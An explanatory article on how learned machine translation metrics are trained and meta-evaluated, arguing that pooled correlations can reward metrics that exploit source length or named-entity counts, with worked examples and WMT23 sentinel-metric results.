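# Source length and named-entity counts as shortcuts in learned machine translation metrics

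## Learned metrics, human scores and how the two are compared

A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to rate new ones. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built one that received only the source text, not the translation it was rating. On Chinese–English test data from 2023, its scores agreed with human scores more closely than those of COMET and BLEURT-20, two established metrics that take the translation as input.

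Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and new translation systems appear every month, so researchers use automatic metrics. Older metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the word or character sequences that a translation shares with a reference, which is a professional translation of the same source. They give little credit to a good translation that uses different words. Learned metrics agree more closely with human ratings, and many researchers have switched to them. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), for instance, switches from BLEU to COMET for its fifth and sixth chapters.

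### How a learned metric is built

The usual starting point is a pretrained multilingual encoder: a network that has already processed large amounts of text in many languages and that converts a passage into vectors of numbers. On top of it developers place a regression head, a few small layers that turn those vectors into a single number, the score. They then train the whole network on translations that people have already scored. If *y*ᵢ is the human score of the *i*-th example and *ŷ*ᵢ the network's prediction, training lowers the mean squared error over all *n* examples:

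(1/*n*) Σ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Only the two scores appear in the formula. A prediction close to the human score lowers the error whatever the network computed it from.

Metrics differ in what they take as input. COMET takes the source, the translation and a reference. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference, and CometKiwi takes the translation and the source. CometKiwi is therefore a reference-free metric, a type also known by the older name quality estimation (QE). *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that the source is the proper standard for judging a translation, because a reference is only one possible rendering of it. The same paper distinguishes the inputs a metric receives from the input that actually determines its score.

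MetricX-25, Google's entry in a 2025 competition between metrics, is a recent example. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025) built it by converting the 12-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3 into an encoder with a regression head. It takes one block of text as input and outputs one number. Their sample input contains a Czech sentence, an English reference, an English machine translation that differs from the reference in one word ("draft" for "draught"), the names of both languages, and a line stating which kind of human score to predict. The reference is optional.

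Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained *MetricX-24* in two stages, as is common. The first stage used direct assessment (DA) scores, and the second used an equal mixture of DA and MQM scores, both of which the next part explains. DA data are plentiful, covering nearly 50 language pairs, but they are noisier than MQM data, which exist for only seven pairs. When they trained the previous version on MQM scores alone in the second stage, its performance on other languages soon declined, so they mixed some DA scores back in.

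MetricX-24's training data also included artificial examples of bad translations. One test paired a translation with a copy that lacked a sentence, or lacked between 20 and 80 percent of its words. Without the artificial examples, a version of MetricX-24 ranked the fuller text higher in about 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, even though its input included a reference translation with the missing content. With the artificial examples, the figure rose to 96%. Training on human scores alone had evidently not taught the network to check reliably whether a translation was complete.

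LLM judges are general language models that developers prompt or tune to list or rate the errors in a translation. One example is GEMBA-MQM, which runs on GPT-4.

### What the human scores measure

In direct assessment (DA), a rater scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. Most of the raters behind the public DA data were not professional translators, and some were stricter than others. Developers often correct for differences between raters by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This does not adjust for how hard the source is to translate, so a text that every system translates badly keeps its low scores.

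In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, professional translators mark each error in a segment, the sentence or short paragraph being scored, and label the error's category and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the penalties now in general use. They fixed a minor error at 1 point, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. Minor punctuation errors receive 0.1 points, and a translation too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors receives 25.

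A short example is easy to score by hand. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The current annotation guidance from WMT (2026) counts an error as major if it confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source, and as minor if the core message survives. On that reading the penalties are:

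| Error | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "I" instead of "We" | major | 5 |
| "Spanish" instead of "Italian" | major | 5 |
| exclamation mark instead of full stop | minor, punctuation | 0.1 |
| **MQM score of the segment** | | **10.1** |

A more lenient annotator might rate the wrong pronoun as a minor error, giving a score of 6.1. Lower is better here, though many papers negate the score so that higher is better.

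A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, and a test set's score is the average over its segments (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*). Neither step divides by the number of words. If a translator makes one minor error per sentence, a one-sentence segment scores 1 and a ten-sentence segment scores 10, although the work is equally good in both.

In 2021, annotators marked at most five errors per segment to reduce the effect of long segments, which kept every score between 0 and 25. More recent data have no such limit. In the 2024 scores, one weak system averaged 26.8 points per segment on speech transcripts, and MetricX-25 therefore no longer caps its output at 25.

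Those 2024 scores give some idea of the size of the effect. In the English–German test set, speech segments averaged about six sentences, against 1.4 for social media, 2.2 for news and 2.9 for fiction. Speech also drew the highest penalties for 18 of the 19 translators in the comparison, two of them human. GPT-4's translations averaged 3.60 penalty points per speech segment, 1.39 per news segment and 0.88 per social media segment. Dividing each figure by the average number of sentences per segment gives about 0.6 in all three cases. Fiction does not fit this pattern (about 0.2), and several other systems fit it less closely. The speech sources were also automatic transcripts with recognition errors, which are a separate source of difficulty. Still, the larger number of sentences per segment probably explains a fair part of the apparently poor translation of speech.

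DA involves no such arithmetic, since the rater picks one number for the whole translation. The same is true of error span annotation (ESA), a newer method in which annotators first mark the errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. Lavie and colleagues used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025, and WMT (2026) chose a variant that shows annotators three translations side by side. Metrics such as MetricX-25 are still trained partly on MQM scores.

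### Measuring agreement

Most of these human scores come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. It mainly runs shared tasks, competitions in which every participant works on the same data; WMT (2025) had ten. One of these tasks has ranked metrics since 2008. The organisers collect translations of the same texts from many systems, have both people and the participants' metrics score them, and rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the human scores. The human scores then become public, and developers train the next metrics on them. A new metric is therefore tested on data much like its training data, so any regularity that persists in the human scores from year to year can improve its ranking, whether or not that regularity concerns translation quality.

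Meta-evaluation measures how well a metric's scores agree with human scores. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe the data as a grid with *N* translation systems on one side and *M* source segments on the other, where each cell holds the score of one translation. The invented grid below has three systems and three segments, and its human scores are MQM penalties. Metric P gives every translation of a source the same score, equal to the average human penalty for that source. Metric Q ranks the translations of each source in the same order as the human scores, but its scores run from 1 to 3 for every source, easy or hard.

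| Source | Human scores (systems A, B, C) | Metric P (A, B, C) | Metric Q (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (short) | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 (medium) | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 (long) | 7, 11, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 1, 3, 2 |

At the *system level*, meta-evaluation averages each system's scores over all sources and compares the averages. The human averages are 4.00 for A, 4.33 for B and 4.67 for C, so A, with the lowest average, is the best system. Metric Q averages 1.67, 2.00 and 2.33, which puts the systems in the same order. Metric P averages 4.33 for all three, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

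The *segment level* concerns the scores of single translations, and here the result depends on which cells one compares. Take Pearson's correlation, the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the two rise together along a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. (The other common statistic, Kendall's tau, looks only at order: it counts the pairs of translations that metric and humans rank the same way and subtracts those they rank in opposite ways.)

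The *pooled correlation* uses all nine cells in one calculation. Metric P scores 0.92 and metric Q 0.37, because most of the variation in the human scores is between sources. P captures this variation perfectly and Q captures none of it. Papers call this version "No Grouping" or "Global".

The *within-source correlation* is the average of the correlations computed separately for each row. Q now scores 1.00. P's correlation is undefined because its numbers never change within a row, so the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, enter the result as zero. The within-source correlation is also called "Segment Grouping", "Segment-Wise" or "group-by-item".

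The *within-system correlation*, or "System Grouping", is the correlation within each column, averaged over the systems. A column contains translations of different sources, so a metric can raise this correlation too by predicting which sources are hard. P scores 0.94 and Q 0.17.

The source-only metric of Perrella and colleagues behaved much like P. It ranked above COMET and BLEURT-20 on the pooled and within-system correlations but last on the within-source correlation.

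Dilanni and Deutsch tested the same mechanism by starting from a perfect metric. They treated real human scores as the metric's output and added a random amount for each source, the same for all translations of that source. This left the order of each source's translations unchanged. Of the four agreement measures they compared, which did not include the within-system one, only the pooled correlation got worse. The pooled correlation therefore depends both on how well a metric separates good translations of a text from bad ones and on how well it separates hard texts from easy ones.

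The within-source correlation has weaknesses too. Each row contains only as many scores as there are systems, usually fewer than 30, and Pearson's correlation is unstable with so few. If every translation in a row is perfect except for one with a trivial slip, that slip determines the whole correlation. Equal scores are also common. Deutsch and colleagues found that in the 2022 English–German data, people had given the same MQM score to 53% of the pairs of translations that shared a source. The pooled correlation also measures something the within-source one leaves out, which is whether a metric can tell good translations from bad in absolute terms, across different texts. WMT's organisers have changed their choice of correlation more than once.

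### Shortcut features

Metric P relies on a *shortcut feature*, a property that predicts human scores in the data but does not itself make a translation good or bad. Perrella and colleagues give two candidates, the length of a text and the number of named entities in it, such as names of people, places and organisations. They imagine a metric that gives a translation a lower score merely for containing many names. If translation systems make more mistakes in sentences full of names, this metric will agree with human scores to some extent without checking any of the names. This thought experiment shows how a name count could work as a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether any real metric uses one.

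Source length and named-entity count are properties of the source text, so they are the same for every translation of it. They can raise a metric's pooled or within-system correlation with human scores, but they cannot help it rank two translations of the same source, so they add nothing to the within-source correlation.

Most of the variation in translation length across a test set comes from source length, because long sources have long translations. The rest is *relative* length, which is how much longer or shorter a translation is than the other translations of the same source. Relative length varies within a row, so a metric that relied on it could gain or lose on all three correlations. It is also harder to dismiss as a shortcut, because a translation much shorter than the others may have left something out, and a metric should mark it down for that. The metric is wrong to mark down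 a short translation that is complete, or a long one that is wordier but no worse.

A faithful translation keeps the names in its source, so competing translations should contain about the same number of names. If one has fewer, it has probably dropped a name or replaced it with a pronoun.

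## Why regression on human scores rewards guessing from the source

A shortcut such as source length can survive training because of a simple property of squared error, the quantity that training reduces. Suppose a network cannot tell certain training examples apart, although their human scores *y* differ. It must then give them all the same prediction, *a*, and its average squared error on them is

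mean of (*y* − *a*)² = variance of *y* + (mean of *y* − *a*)²

The network's output does not affect the variance. The second term is zero when *a* equals the mean, so the best prediction is the mean, E[*y* | *x*], which is the expected human score given the input *x*.

Researchers sometimes train on this average directly. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) describes a version of MetricX that receives only the source text. If two translations of a source had human scores of 76 and 98, the developers trained the network to predict the average, 87. Training on the two scores separately would have favoured the same number. An output of 87 misses each score by 11 points, for an average squared error of 121, whereas an output of 76 matches one score but misses the other by 22, for an average of 242.

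### Imperfect error detection

An ordinary metric also receives the translation, so it could in principle distinguish the 76 from the 98. But the *x* in the formula covers only what the network extracts from its input. For example, MetricX-24 often failed to penalise a missing sentence, which anyone could find by comparing the two texts, until its developers added artificial examples. If a network extracts nothing about errors, its best prediction is the average score for sources of that kind. Most metrics presumably detect some errors and miss others, so their best prediction lies between that average and the score suggested by the evidence they extract.

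Some invented numbers illustrate the compromise. From here on, scores are negated penalties, so higher is better. Every translation is either correct, with a score of 0, or contains one major error, with a score of −5. Systems mistranslate 20% of short sources and 60% of long ones. The network has an internal error signal that fires for 80% of the wrong translations and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Short source | Long source |
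|---|---|---|
| Best prediction without any error signal | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Best prediction when the signal fires | −2.50 | −4.29 |
| Best prediction when it does not fire | −0.29 | −1.36 |
| Average prediction for *correct* translations | −0.74 | −1.95 |

The same signal leads to different scores for short and long sources. When it fires on a short source, the chance of a real error is 50%, because correct translations are so common there that false alarms are common too. On a long source, the chance is 86%. As the bottom row shows, correct translations of long sources therefore score an average of 1.2 points lower than correct translations of short ones, although both should score 0. No other way of combining this signal with length gives a smaller squared error.

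With a perfect signal, the best predictions would be 0 and −5 for every source, and length would not affect them. A metric should therefore rely less on the source as it gets better at finding errors.

This argument describes the best possible predictor. A real network learns from limited data, so it may fall well short of that predictor or learn patterns that hold only by chance. The algebra gives the direction in which training pushes a metric, but experiments are needed to measure how far any particular metric has moved. The argument also applies only to metrics trained on human scores. BLEU and judges like GEMBA-MQM have no such training, so if their scores fall with length, something else must be the cause.

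### From a hard source to a low score

Sources that are long or full of names are harder to translate, so systems make more errors in them, and annotators deduct points for those errors. In this causal account, length affects the score only through the errors, so knowing the source length adds information about the translation only for someone who doesn't already have a complete list of its errors.

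The evidence for the first step is better for length than for names. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found long segments, rare words and proper nouns the hardest to translate. But that work used automatic metrics to judge difficulty, so the finding about proper nouns is circular if metrics penalise names for no good reason. Long texts also tend to contain more names, so a name count could predict human scores even if names themselves cause no trouble. Training does not separate these possibilities, since using any feature that predicts the score reduces the error.

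### Variation between sources and within them

How much a metric can gain from guessing depends on how much human scores vary from source to source. Each score's distance from the overall mean has two parts: the distance from the overall mean to the mean for its source, and the distance from there to the score itself. When one squares these distances and adds them up over all translations, the cross terms cancel, leaving

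total sum of squares = between-source sum of squares + within-source sum of squares

Suppose three sources have two translations each. An *averaging metric* gives both translations of a source that source's mean human score. A *ranking metric* gives +0.5 to the better translation of each source and −0.5 to the worse one, and has no information about which sources are hard.

| Source | Human scores | Averaging metric | Ranking metric |
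|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | −3, −4 | −3.5, −3.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | −8, −9 | −8.5, −8.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |

The overall mean is −4.17. The source means differ from it by 3.67, 0.67 and −4.33. Their squares are 13.44, 0.44 and 18.78, and since each source has two translations, the between-source sum of squares is 65.33. Each of the six scores lies 0.5 from its source mean, so the within-source sum of squares is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. The total is 66.83, and 98% of it is variation between sources.

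To get a pooled correlation, one multiplies each human deviation from the mean by the metric's deviation, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

- averaging metric: 65.33 / √(65.33 × 66.83) = 0.99
- ranking metric: 1.5 / √(1.5 × 66.83) = 0.15

The result is reversed when the correlation is computed within each source. The ranking metric scores 1, and the averaging metric counts as zero, as metric P did earlier. The within-system correlation again favours the averaging metric, which uses only the source.

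If long sources lead systems to make more errors, then length has a causal effect on quality, and probably a fairly stable one. But length is not itself a defect. A long translation can be flawless, so a reader can't tell from a word count whether a particular translation is.

MQM scoring raises a further difficulty because it sums penalties without dividing by length. If a translator makes one minor error in every 50 words, the expected penalty is 0.4 points for a 20-word text and 4 points for a 200-word text, even though neither text is harder per word. In a simpler example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a segment with two major errors scores −10. Repeating the source and its translation once within the segment lowers the score to −20, although the translation is no worse. A metric that reproduces MQM scores faithfully must therefore give longer texts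 lower scores on average, and to that extent length is part of the target.

This does not justify penalizing a long text without errors, because its sum is zero at any length. However, the chance that a text has no errors falls with length. If 90% of sentences are flawless and errors occur independently, 59% of five-sentence texts are flawless. There is therefore some statistical reason for a network that often misses errors to score the longer text lower, even when it detects none. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) accept in *Penalizing Length* that a slight decrease of this kind might be expected, but they consider the drops they measured on error-free texts too large to be explained this way.

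In the same example, a network that outputs −4.17 for every translation has a mean squared error of 11.14. Learning the mean score for each of the three sources reduces this to 0.25, while learning only which translation in each pair is better reduces it to 10.89. After the network learns the source means, it can still reduce the error by learning which translation is better, but only by the remaining 0.25.

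A general formula covers metrics that do some of both. Let *h* be the share of the variation in human scores that lies between sources, and *m* the same share for the metric. Let *B* be the correlation between the two sets of source means, and *W* the correlation between the two sets of distances from those means. Then

pooled correlation = √(*h* × *m*) × *B* + √((1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*)) × *W*

The averaging metric has *m* = 1 and the ranking metric has *m* = 0, which gives the two results above. A metric with perfect source means and a realistic spread within sources, so that *B* is 1 and *m* equals *h*, is more instructive. If it orders the translations of each source at random, its pooled correlation in this example is 0.978, and perfect ordering would raise that by only 0.022, to 1.

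Dilanni and Deutsch make the same point using pairs of scores. They prove that Pearson's correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between all the pairwise differences in those sets. The pooled version therefore includes differences between translations of unrelated texts, which they do not consider strictly comparable. In the six-score example, 12 of the 15 pairs compare translations of different sources. The 2024 test sets they used had 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 segments, so only about one pair in a thousand shares a source. Their own measure, pairwise difference Pearson, uses only the pairs that share a source. When every source has the same number of translations, it equals *W* in the formula.

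Real human scores depend much less on the source than the invented ones do. Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty, for a given translator and target language, as the quality score of that translator's output. Across four translation systems and human translators, difficulty for one correlated with difficulty for another at only 0.11 to 0.22 (Kendall's tau). They also report a ceiling of 0.22 for predicting difficulty from the source alone, or 0.30 for a method that knows the target language. Disagreement between annotators presumably lowers all these figures, but much of the variation in scores still cannot come from a property of the source that affects every system alike.

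The between-source part may reflect real differences in translation quality. The translations of source 3 may contain more errors than those of source 1, and a metric that detected those errors would deserve credit. But the pooled correlation gives the same credit to a metric that only measured the length of the source.

### A metric that penalises names

Perrella and colleagues imagine a metric that marks translations down merely for containing many names. Suppose that the three sources in the same example contain 0, 2 and 5 names, and that the metric's score is minus the number of names in the translation. Its pooled correlation with the human scores is then 0.99, as high as that of the averaging metric, and its within-source correlation is zero.

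The within-source result of zero holds only if translations keep every name, and faulty ones sometimes drop one. Suppose the worse translation of source 3 leaves out one of its five names. The metric then gives it −4 and the better translation −5, so it ranks the worse translation higher, yet its pooled correlation is still 0.96. A metric that penalises length can make the same mistake by scoring a translation higher for leaving out a clause, and its pooled correlation can also stay high.

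### Is length really spurious?

Perrella and colleagues call length and name counts *spurious* correlates of quality, meaning they have no causal relation to it. That is only partly right. If long sources lead systems to make more errors, then length does have a causal relation to quality, and probably a fairly stable one. But length is not itself a defect. A long translation can be flawless, and a word count can't show whether a particular one is.

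Another difficulty is that summed MQM penalties grow with length even at a constant error rate. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) gives the example of a segment with two major errors, which scores −10. If the source and its translation are repeated once within the segment, the score falls to −20, although the translation is no worse. This length effect is part of the regression target, so a metric that reproduces MQM scores faithfully must give longer texts lower scores on average.

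This does not justify penalizing a long text without errors, whose sum is zero at any length. But the chance that a text has no errors falls with length. If 90% of sentences are flawless and errors occur independently, only 59% of five-sentence texts are flawless. So if a network often misses errors and detects none in either of two texts, scoring the longer one lower has some statistical justification. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) allow for a marginal decrease of this kind, but they consider the drops they measured on error-free texts too large to be explained this way.

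How much of the length effect is arithmetic depends on how the human scores are calculated. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) built paragraphs of one to ten sentences from sentences that people had already rated. They summed the sentence scores for MQM and averaged them for direct assessment (DA). A paragraph of ten sentences of equal quality therefore has ten times the MQM penalty of one sentence but the same DA score. The researchers say the choice doesn't affect meta-evaluation, because correlations ignore scale. That holds for their own tests, which separated paragraphs by number of sentences and compared translations of the same source. The choice would matter in training data or a pooled test that mixed lengths.

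### Dividing penalties by length

Summing differs from the way translation companies use MQM. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scoring models of the MQM Council, which develops the framework. The basic model divides the penalty total by the number of words evaluated and subtracts the result, as a percentage, from 100. One minor error in 20 words gives a score of 95, and so do ten minor errors in 200 words. A client might accept ten minor errors or two major ones per thousand words, a pass mark of 99.

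WMT has also used a target of this type. According to *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), that year's shared task on quality estimation divided the summed penalties by the length of the translation and subtracted the result from 1. With one major error, a 20-word translation scored 0.75 and a 100-word translation scored 0.95. Under this formula, length alone does not lower a score. If anything, a network trained on these scores would learn to treat a single detected error as less serious in a long text.

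Dividing by word count causes problems too, especially for the short segments on which developers train and test metrics. A single disputed minor error moves the score of a ten-word sentence by 10 points and that of a thousand-word document by a tenth of a point. Lommel and colleagues hold that samples below about 250 words are too small for this kind of scoring unless they make up the whole text, and that automatic scoring of single sentences makes no sense with any method. Their reasons are that linguists often disagree about individual errors and that such small samples have very large statistical uncertainty. This is a strong objection to passing or failing a translation on one sentence, but a weaker one to meta-evaluation, which combines thousands of scores. Noise in those scores lowers the correlation without making the results meaningless.

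*LQM* (2026), which proposes a linguistically motivated version of MQM, avoids the distortion by dividing the total penalty across a test set by the total length. This method suits comparisons between systems, but it yields no scores for individual segments, so a metric that rates single segments could not train on the result.

Proportional scoring is too lenient on long documents. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators might fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. These evaluators would not accept seven such errors in seven pages, and would rather fail the text at three or four. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three institutions how many minor errors would be acceptable in samples of 1 to 20 pages. They presented the lengths in random order and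 told the managers not to calculate. At all three institutions, the acceptable number rose with length but ever more slowly, roughly as a logarithm. Proportional scaling overestimated how many errors the managers would tolerate in long texts, in some cases by up to 50%.

If these managers are typical, expert judgement lies between the two formulas. A fixed limit on summed penalties allows the same number of errors at any length, while a limit on errors per word allows ten times as many in a text ten times as long. The managers allowed more errors in the longer text, but fewer than ten times as many. The evidence is modest because it consists of stated intuitions from three organisations, and because the shortest sample was a 250-word page, longer than a typical segment in metric research.

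For single segments there is some evidence in favour of plain counts. In the English–German study by Kocmi and colleagues, which used error span annotation, the annotators' overall scores followed the number of errors more closely than the number divided by segment length:

| Type of error | Correlation of the overall score with the count | With the count divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Major | −0.52 | −0.37 |
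| Missing content | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Minor | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The annotators had just marked each error and could still see them all, which may have encouraged them to think in counts. They did not have to add the errors up, though, and they apparently adjusted little for length. Their scores correlated at −0.16 with source length and at only −0.06 with translation length. So human scores are weakly linked to length even where no formula produces the link, either because longer texts are harder or because they offer more room for errors.

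### A statistical prior or a faulty instrument

Translations of long sources usually contain more errors, so one can defend a metric that gives them lower scores as using a sound *prior*, an expectation formed before looking at the evidence. If the metric detects errors imperfectly, using this prior makes its scores for a mix of short and long sources more accurate on average than ignoring length would. In the invented example with the error signal, the average prediction was −1 for short sources and −3 for long ones, which matched the true averages.

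The same metric is defective as a measuring instrument. Zhang and colleagues define length bias as the difference between a metric's average score for translations of a given length and their true quality, and they test for it by holding quality constant while length changes. The invented predictor fails this test because its scores for correct translations averaged −0.74 or −1.95 depending on the source. Although its scores are right on average for each length, they are wrong on average for each level of quality. As long as translations of long sources do contain more errors and the metric misses some of them, no predictor can be right in both senses.

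A cheap thermometer has the same problem. Blending its readings with the usual temperature for the date might reduce its average error over a year, but would make it worse at revealing an unusually cold day in July. Most people would want the raw reading, because they can look up the usual temperature themselves but cannot easily recover the raw reading from a blended one. This asymmetry is the best argument for the instrument view of metrics, since a user can always combine a clean quality score with a separate estimate of difficulty.

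Proietti and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the paper that calls length spurious, argue that features such as length are what define a text's difficulty. They therefore build separate estimators for difficulty and judge those by the within-system correlation. They add that judging ordinary metrics by this correlation would favour the ones that predict source difficulty rather than purely translation quality.

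The dispute matters little when choosing between systems on a shared test set, because every system translates the same sources and a penalty that depends only on the source lowers all their averages equally. It matters when comparing scores for different texts, and more so as systems improve, because the metric's prior comes from its training data. Suppose that newer systems get 20% of long sources wrong instead of 60%, which raises the true average for long sources from −3 to −1. A metric that falls back on the old average still outputs −3, so it can no longer be defended as right on average.

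## Experiments with metrics that see only part of the input

Researchers can test whether a translation metric needs both the source and the translation by training a network on human scores with one of the two texts withheld. They then measure how well the network's scores agree with people's. If agreement stays high, a metric can do well on the test without comparing the two texts, so a good result from a metric that sees both doesn't prove that it compares them.

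### Language inference without the premise

The method became popular in natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. Someone who reads only the hypothesis should not be able to tell that the two sentences contradict each other.

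In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone and tested it on ten datasets. On SNLI, a large dataset built from image captions, it chose the right label 69% of the time, compared with 34% for a baseline that always chose the most common label and 89% for the best model given both sentences. The classifier also beat the baseline on five other datasets, and on one of them it beat the best published result. It did no better than the baseline on the remaining four.

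One likely reason for the SNLI result is that crowd workers, asked to write one hypothesis for each label, fell into habits. Some words then appeared mostly with one label, so a model could use them to predict it. Researchers still train such baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes one built on the language model ELECTRA.

### Quality estimation with one text missing

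Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, applied the idea to reference-free metrics. They used eight datasets from the quality estimation tasks of 2018 and 2019, with texts from IT, science and technology. The human scores were edit rates rather than DA or MQM scores. An edit rate measures how much of a translation a professional had to change, from 0 for no changes to 1 for a complete rewrite.

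For each dataset they trained a multilingual version of the language model BERT on the source and translation together, on the source alone, and on the translation alone, and averaged the results of five training runs. The second column below gives the correlation with human edit rates when the model had both texts. The other two columns give the share of that correlation that remained when it had only one.

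| Dataset (type of translation system) | Both texts | Source only | Translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English 2018 (statistical) | 0.697 | 62.0% | 81.2% |
| English–Czech 2018 (statistical) | 0.609 | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| English–German 2018 (neural) | 0.456 | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| English–German 2018 (statistical) | 0.597 | 71.2% | 100.3% |
| English–Latvian 2018 (neural) | 0.621 | 68.8% | 77.3% |
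| English–Latvian 2018 (statistical) | 0.509 | 82.5% | 93.9% |
| English–German 2019 (neural) | 0.423 | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| English–Russian 2019 (neural) | 0.439 | 75.2% | 95.9% |

When converted back into correlations, the source-only results are between 0.40 and 0.54 on seven datasets and 0.33 on English–Russian. On one dataset, adding the second text did not improve the result.

Some of the cues were unexpected, such as quotation marks in the English–German translations. The sentences came from IT manuals and often followed a pattern like "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those needed almost no editing, so a model could do fairly well by looking for quotation marks.

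Sun and colleagues also tested the models that had both texts. They shuffled the source sentences so that each translation was paired with the wrong source, and changed the correct edit rate to 1. The models still gave good scores to fluent translations and to simple sources, whether or not the two texts were related. The reported correlations, all between −0.04 and 0.05, are hard to interpret, because a correlation is undefined if every correct answer is 1. But a model that gives a good score to a source and a fluent translation of some other sentence is clearly not comparing their meanings.

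These models were small by today's standards, and each had only about 10,000 to 33,000 training examples. Each dataset also had only one translation per source, all from a single system, so there was no within-source correlation to compute. On such data, a perfect estimate of how hard each source is for that system would also be a perfect estimate of translation quality.

### The source-only metric at WMT23

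WMT's metrics task has many translations of each source, so researchers can separate difficulty from quality. Perrella and colleagues used it to test three networks they call *sentinel metrics*. Sentinel-src, already mentioned, receives only the source, sentinel-cand only the translation, and sentinel-ref only the reference.

All three metrics have the same design. The text goes into XLM-RoBERTa large, a pretrained multilingual encoder, which computes a vector for a marker at the start of the text. That vector passes through two layers, of 512 and 128 units, and comes out as one number. Training followed the recipe for a recent version of COMET and minimised the mean squared error, first in one pass through DA scores from 2017 to 2020 and then in one pass through MQM scores from before 2023.

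The test used the human MQM scores from WMT's 2023 metrics task and compared the three networks with 32 other metrics. These are some of the Pearson correlations for Chinese–English:

| Metric | Pooled | Within-system | Within-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.421 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.625 | 0.580 | 0.373 |
| **Translation-only** | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.201 |
| **Source-only** | 0.540 | 0.561 | 0.000 |
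| **Reference-only** | 0.506 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.378 | 0.434 |
| CometKiwi | 0.442 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.345 | 0.364 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.378 | 0.330 | 0.371 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.208 |
| chrF | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.263 |

The source-only metric's pooled correlation was 0.14 higher than COMET's, and its within-system correlation was 0.22 higher. The only metrics with a higher pooled correlation than the source-only metric were the translation-only metric and both the reference-based and reference-free versions of XCOMET and MetricX.

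The zeros in the last column follow from the design of the metrics. Like metric P, a source-only metric gives every translation of a source the same score, so its within-source correlation counts as zero. The same is true of the reference-only metric, since all translations of a source share one reference. Perrella and colleagues note that they expected these zeros. The pooled and within-system figures are more informative, because the design did not guarantee that a network would find so much predictive information in the source.

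These results also set a minimum for how much human scores depend on the source. When a metric's scores do not vary within a source, the general formula for the pooled correlation reduces to √*h* × *B*, where *h* is the between-source share of the variation in human scores and *B* is the correlation between source means. Since *B* cannot exceed 1, the source-only metric's correlation of 0.540 on Chinese–English means that *h* is at least 0.540², or 29%. The true share is higher unless the metric predicted every source's average human score perfectly.

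The source-only metric did slightly better within systems than on the pooled data, while XCOMET, GEMBA-MQM and COMET did worse. Pooled human scores vary partly because some systems translate better than others, which no metric can predict from the source alone. Evaluating each system separately removes this variation, which improves the source-only metric's results and lowers those of the three metrics that could predict it.

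### GEMBA-MQM's change of rank

Perrella and colleagues rank the metrics in groups, so metrics can share a rank if the difference between them is not statistically significant. GEMBA-MQM came 7th on the pooled correlation and 9th on the within-system one, behind all three sentinel metrics. On the within-source correlation, it shared first place with one other metric. The source-only metric came 4th on the pooled correlation, 3rd on the within-system one and last on the within-source one.

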